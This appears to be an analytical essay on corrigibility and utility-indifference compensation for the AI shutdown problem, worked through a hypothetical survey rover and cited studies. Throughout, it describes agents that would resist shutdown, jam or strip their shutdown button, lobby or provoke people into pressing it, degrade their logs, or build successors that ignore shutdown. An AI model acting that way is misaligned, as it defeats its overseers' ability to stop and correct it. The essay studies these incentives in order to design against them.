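Suppose the operators have established that the rover would earn 6 on average. After a particular reading, the data still allow any payment from 2 to 10, and the designer has to choose one. How much the choice matters depends on what the agent can gain from a mistake.

### What an error is worth to the agent

Let μ be the payment that would make the agent exactly indifferent. When presses are unrelated to how a run would have gone, μ is the average continuation return. Let the expected payment be μ + e, so that e is the payment error, and let p be the probability of a press. The agent's expected utility is

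$$(1-p)\,\mu + p\,(\mu+e) = \mu + pe$$

Changing the probability of a press by d is therefore worth e × d. An agent that expects too little gains by making a press less likely, and one that expects too much gains by making it more likely. (If operators press for reasons they don't record, resisting and seeking shutdown have different break-even payments, so each has its own e.)

Suppose the payer always gives the rover the lower bound of 2. The error is −4, so the rover gains (−4) × (−0.4) = 1.6 by cutting the probability of a press from 50% to 10%. It would give up as much as 1.6 units of survey work to do this. If the payer always gives the upper bound of 10, the rover gains the same amount by raising the probability from 50% to 90%.

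An error in the compensation does no harm if every trick for changing the probability of shutdown loses the agent more than it gains. If a trick loses the agent k in expectation and changes the probability by d, the agent ignores it as long as the error is smaller than k/|d|. For example, if the rover loses only 0.01 units by cutting the probability from 50% to 10%, an underpayment of more than 0.025 units gives it a reason to do so.

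*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which it should build electric cars. In each time step it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press when each electric car built after the press earned less than 2, for an earlier press when each earned more than 2, and not at all when each earned exactly 2.

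Holtman tried rewards half a unit apart, so the simulation doesn't show how close to 2 the reward has to be, but the formula gives an estimate. Each lobbying step moved the press by 0.6 time steps and meant one fewer petrol car, worth 2. If r is the reward for an electric car after the press, lobbying is worthwhile only when 0.6 × 10 × |2 − r| is more than 2, ignoring discounting and the rounding of press times to whole steps. Any reward between about 1.67 and 2.33 would then be safe. For an agent with ten times the lobbying power, the safe range would shrink to between 1.97 and 2.03.

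### Paying one end of the range

A designer who worries mainly about resistance might choose the upper end, reasoning that an agent that wants to be shut down is at least easy to stop. But an agent that gets too much compensation and can't press its own button has a reason to make people press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do something harmful to convince them. It may also do no useful work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) covers machines that learn what people want from their instructions. In one of its games, a large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when its goals are correct.

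Always paying the upper end, or always the lower end, also usually produces the wrong average payment. Using any single compatible model throughout would produce the correct average, but this payer switches models from one reading to the next. Each upper end is at least as large as the payment under any one model, so upper ends average at least the correct amount, and usually more. Lower ends usually average less.

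The bias can be large. In the grid-world study by Lally and colleagues, the lower bounds on a good policy's return averaged 249 and the upper bounds 387, while the true value was 333. If the observed paths were shutdowns and the good policy were continued operation, paying the lower bound would give the agent 84 too little on average, and paying the upper bound would give it 54 too much. The underpaid agent would gain 8.4 by making a press of the shutdown button ten percentage points less likely, and the overpaid agent would gain 5.4 by making it ten points more likely. With 100 paths, the standard errors of the two averages are about 12 and 4, so chance doesn't explain the gaps.

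Another fault of upper-end payments is that they reward the agent for leaving a more random record. Suppose returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A rover that leaves the same reading after every shutdown gets 5, which is correct. If it also tosses a coin and logs the result, each record has a probability of 1/2 and the upper end rises to 7.5. With three coins it rises to about 9.4. The payer may be sure that the coins have nothing to do with survey work, but that is an assumption about the pairing, which the bounds without assumptions don't include.

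Paying the lower end has the opposite effect. The three coins would reduce the payment to about 0.6, so the rover does best by making its record as predictable as possible. It might switch off its instruments as it shuts down, leaving operators without the log they need to find out what went wrong.

### Midpoints and averages

The midpoint of the range looks like a sensible compromise. After any one reading, it is the payment with the smallest possible error. It also gives the right average if the record has only two possible values. The model that gives the highest payment after one reading assigns that reading to the runs with the highest returns, which leaves the lowest returns for the other reading. The upper end for one reading and the lower end for the other therefore come from the same model. If the readings have probabilities q and 1 − q, and U and L are the ends of each range, then

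$$qU_1+(1-q)L_2=\mu, \qquad qL_1+(1-q)U_2=\mu$$

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives

$$q\,\frac{U_1+L_1}{2}+(1-q)\,\frac{U_2+L_2}{2}=\mu$$

With three readings, this argument fails because the runs left over after one reading are split between the other two. Suppose a run returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns 0, and the three readings are equally likely. All the successful runs could share one reading, so the bounds after any reading are 0 and 0.1 ÷ (1/3) = 0.3. The midpoint is therefore 0.15 for every reading, which is 50% above the correct average of 0.1.

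The error can be much larger when high returns are rare and the record is detailed. In the earlier example where 99 runs in 100 earn 2 and the other earns 402, the average is 6. If the record has 100 equally likely values, the range after each one is 2 to 402, so the midpoint is always 202. Rare disasters make the midpoint too low. If the distribution of returns is symmetric, the midpoint equals the average, so the payer gains nothing by calculating the range. In the grid world, the midpoints averaged 318 instead of 333, although a gap that small could be partly due to chance.

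The ordinary average avoids all of these problems, and so does a single compatible model if the payer uses it for every run. On a noisier version of the grid, Lally and colleagues found that estimates from the Gumbel-max model averaged close to the true return, even though it is only one of many models that fit. For an agent that knows no more than the payer, both rules give an error of 0, and the ordinary average is easier to calculate and audit.

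### Rules for choosing under partial identification

Statisticians and economists face a similar choice when data give only a range for the effect of each medical treatment. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) traces the general approach to the statistician Abraham Wald, who described a decision as a game against nature. Manski later applied it to treatments.

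Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares the main decision rules. Suppose treatment A would give a benefit of between 3 and 9, and treatment B between 5 and 6. A pessimist compares the lowest values and chooses B, while an optimist compares the highest and chooses A. A third rule minimises the largest possible regret, the benefit lost by not choosing the better treatment. Choosing A could lose at most 6 − 3 = 3, and choosing B at most 9 − 5 = 4, so this rule favours A. Assigning patients at random, with a 4/7 probability of getting A, lowers the largest expected regret to 12/7, or about 1.7. Cui concludes that no rule is best by every standard.

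Pessimism makes sense when choosing treatments because more benefit is always better. The simulation evidence also concerns choices where more is better. On one path through the noisy grid that narrowly missed the dangerous square, Lally and colleagues found that the lowest total reward across sampled models was 14 for the worst-case policy and −598 for the Gumbel-max policy. That is a good reason to plan for the worst when choosing actions. But a payment can be too high as well as too low, and paying the lower end of the range guards only against paying too much.

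Regret carries over better to payments because it measures the distance from the right choice in either direction. But randomising doesn't help. A patient gets either A or B, while a payment can already take any value in between, and an expected utility maximiser treats a coin toss between 2 and 10 as a payment of 6.

Cui also gives an example in which bounds lead to a worse decision than ordinary estimates. A treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points in two equally large groups. Nothing hidden distorts the data, but the analyst doesn't know that. An ordinary analysis recommends treating everyone, and so do the bounds for the whole population if the analyst minimises the largest regret. But separate bounds for each group lead the analyst to withhold the treatment from one of them. Similarly, midpoint payments for detailed records can turn a correct payment of 6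 into one of 202.

Cui suggests starting with an ordinary estimate and using the bounds to check it. In data on the education and wages of 3,010 young men, this changed the recommendation about going to college for only 53 of them. A payer could do the same by paying the ordinary average unless the bounds exclude it, in which case the payer would pay the nearer bound. In the earlier example with dusty panels, test-chamber experiments put the payment between 7.6 and 9.2 after a high reading and between 2.8 and 4.4 after a low one. The payer would pay 7.6 after a high reading and 4.4 after a low one. These average 6 because the example is symmetric. In other cases, the payer would have to check the average and adjust the payments if it was wrong.

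### Which errors the data can reveal

Koch and Imai ask when data are enough to score a decision that people judge partly by what would have happened otherwise. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have survived untreated than to fail to save one who would have died. Scoring a treatment policy this way requires knowing how many patients would survive only with treatment and how many only without it, which no trial can reveal. Koch and Imai proved that, when treatment choice is as good as random given the recorded facts, data can determine the expected score only if the score is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of just one option.

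The average payment error is additive, so operators can measure it as the average payment after a press minus the average return without one. They may not be able to measure the average squared gap between the payment and the return in the same run, which a payer might want to minimise. A flat payment of 6 is always 4 away from the rover's return, so its average squared gap is 16 under every compatible model. Paying 10 after a high reading and 2 after a low one gives 0 if readings and returns move together, 32 if they are unrelated and 64 if they move oppositely. Data from ordinary shutdown trials cannot show which of these three values is correct, however many trials are run.

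### When the agent knows the weather

The choice of payment is hardest when the agent has private information. In the hidden-weather example, the rover would earn 10 in good weather and 2 in bad, and the payer sees only a meter that matches the weather with an unknown probability q. Suppose the payer wants the average to be 6. The payments must then be 6 + t after a high reading and 6 − t after a low one, for some t. The error in good weather is

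$$q(6+t)+(1-q)(6-t)-10 = -4+t(2q-1)$$

and the error in bad weather is the same size with the opposite sign. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest possible error is 4 + |t|. It is smallest when t = 0, so the best the payer can guarantee is an error of 4, by paying a flat 6.

Dropping the requirement about the average wouldn't improve this guarantee. If the meter were unrelated to the weather, the rover's expected payment would be the same in good and bad weather, and 6 is the only number within 4 of both 10 and 2.

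| Rule | After high | After low | Average error | Largest error in either weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 2 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Upper end | 10 | 10 | +4 | 8 |
| Midpoint or ordinary average | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Model in which readings follow the weather | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 if correct, 8 if reversed |

The flat payment does best because it doesn't depend on the meter reading. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) describes a similar case, where the rule with the smallest worst-case squared regret treats half the population regardless of the data. Such rules are safe but not very useful. Under the flat payment, a rover that knows the weather is good still has an error of −4, so cutting the chance of a press from 50% to 10% is worth 1.6 to it.

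The answer changes if engineers are confident that the meter matches the weather at least half the time. The largest possible error is then 4 for every t from 0 to 8, so the payer could pay a flat 6, or 10 and 2, or even 14 and −2, with the same guarantee. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that such ties are common when data only partially identify the better treatment. Several rules can share the smallest worst-case regret but lead to very different decisions.

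The payer can break this tie by comparing the payments in the other cases too. Paying 10 and 2 is at least as good as the flat payment in every case the engineers consider possible, and better in all but one.

Stronger evidence about the meter lowers the maximum error that the payer can guarantee. If the meter matches the weather with a probability of at least q₀, where q₀ is above 1/2, the maximum error is smallest when t = 4/q₀, and it equals 4(1 − q₀)/q₀. For q₀ = 3/4, the payments are about 11.33 after a high reading and 0.67 after a low one, with an error of at most about 1.33. Paying 10 and 2 would allow an error of up to 2. Experiments on the meter can therefore help the payer far more than a better rule for choosing within the original range.

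A payer who can't get such evidence might rely on a best guess. Suppose the payer thinks there is a 90% chance that readings follow the weather and a 10% chance that they are exactly reversed. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the best payments are 9.2 and 2.8. The error is 0.8 if the more likely model is correct and 7.2 if it isn't. The expected squared error is 5.76, compared with 16 for the flat payment. But the 90% is the payer's judgement, and shutdown trials will never correct it.

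The payer may also consider underpayment worse than overpayment, because underpayment leads to resistance. If each unit of underpayment is three times as bad, the flat payment with the smallest worst-case harm is 8, which is 2 too low in good weather and 6 too high in bad. However, a rover that doesn't know the weather would expect to be overpaid by 2, so it would have a reason to seek shutdown. The payer can safely err toward overpayment only if the rover would find it difficult to provoke a press or would lose a lot by doing so.

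### An agent with no preference inside the range

Another approach is to give the agent the whole range instead of one number. The rover would then prefer one act to another only if that act did better for every payment c from 2 to 10. Leaving the button alone gives the rover 3 + c/2, which ranges from 4 to 8, while jamming the button at a cost of 1 gives it 5. Jamming is better for some payments in the range and worse for others, so the rover has no preference.

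This is more robust than exact indifference. An indifferent rover would jam the button for even a tiny gain. A rover that uses the range prefers jamming only if jamming is better than leaving the button alone at every payment, which takes a gain of more than 2 units. The theorem that Thorstad examines predicts interference only from agents that prefer one branch to the other, so it doesn't apply to an agent without such a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for preferences with gaps. In its version of the shutdown problem, a machine's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

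But a rover with no preference for jamming the button doesn't necessarily have a reason to leave it alone. The rover rejects jamming at every payment only if jamming costs more than 2 units. If it costs less, the rover might jam the button on some days and not on others. The same problem could affect its normal work, since it might have no preference between two survey routes that carry different risks of a button press.

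The designer could fill the gap by having the rover compare acts separately for runs with a press and runs without one. It would then prefer an act that is at least as good in both kinds of run and better in one. Suppose a trick loses the rover 1 unit and cuts the chance of a press to 10%. It makes runs without a press worse and runs with a press no better, so the rover rejects it. This rule needs no compensation, so the designer wouldn't need to know its range. The rule does depend on interference losing the rover something.

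### Problems that exact compensation leaves

Basing the payment on what the stopped run would have earned fixes at least one fault in the original formula. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula sets the payment at 10. The agent expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. If the payer instead used the coin's actual result, the payment after tails would be 0 and the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

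Other faults remain even when the payment error is 0. The expected utility μ + pe is then the same for any probability of a press, so any other consideration, however small, determines what the agent does. Carey shows this with a machine whose goal may contain a sign error. People can stop it when it reaches a certain state, and it then receives the utility it would have expected from continuing. The machine accepts shutdown if avoiding that state would slightly lower its utility, but avoids the state if doing so would slightly raise it. In the second case, no instructions from the people give them a positive expected result. Carey considers a gain just as realistic as a loss, because the machine might find another use for the parts of the button.

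Suppose the rover can strip out the receiver for its shutdown command and use the parts to gain 0.1 units. With exact compensation, it will do so. The payer could prevent this by overpaying. If the chance of a press is 50%, an extra 0.2 units per press makes keeping the receiver worth 0.1. But raising the chance of a press from 50% to 100% is then also worth 0.1, so the rover will seek shutdown if doing so uses less than 0.1 units.

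Carey also considers setting the payment equal to what the machine would earn by avoiding shutdown altogether. The machine is then indifferent, which often leaves its choice undefined. It could let people decide whenever it is indifferent, but it would then have to ask them about every act that might change the chance of shutdown, and would lose most of the autonomy that made it useful.

Compensation also gives an agent no reason to ensure that the machines it builds will stop. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a construction site. They prove that it won't accept any loss on its normal task to make the machinery obey the shutdown button.

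For example, suppose the rover can launch drones that ignore the button, and using drones that obey would reduce its survey work by 0.01 units. If a shutdown with drones still drilling is worth −100 instead of 0, the formula subtracts that −100 and raises the compensation by 100. The rover then loses nothing when the button is pressed, so it launches the drones that ignore the button to avoid losing the 0.01. If the compensation excluded the 100, the rover would have a reason to build obedient drones, but if a fault made them disobedient, the rover would also have a very strong reason to prevent a press.

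Carey and Everitt describe a variant called causal indifference, in which the agent evaluates its plans as though something outside its control decided whether the button is pressed. If the button were pressed half the time, the rover would lose 50 units on average by building disobedient drones, so it would build obedient ones. It would still have no reason to give its operators the information they need to press the button at the right time.

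In Holtman's design, the agent calculates the balancing payment when someone presses the button. Holtman proves that this design meets all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set, including the one about successors. The proof covers a large class of environments but excludes hostile ones, where something may be strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also reports that a later paper describes an agent that provably meets all five requirements but is still less willing to accept correction than its designers would want.
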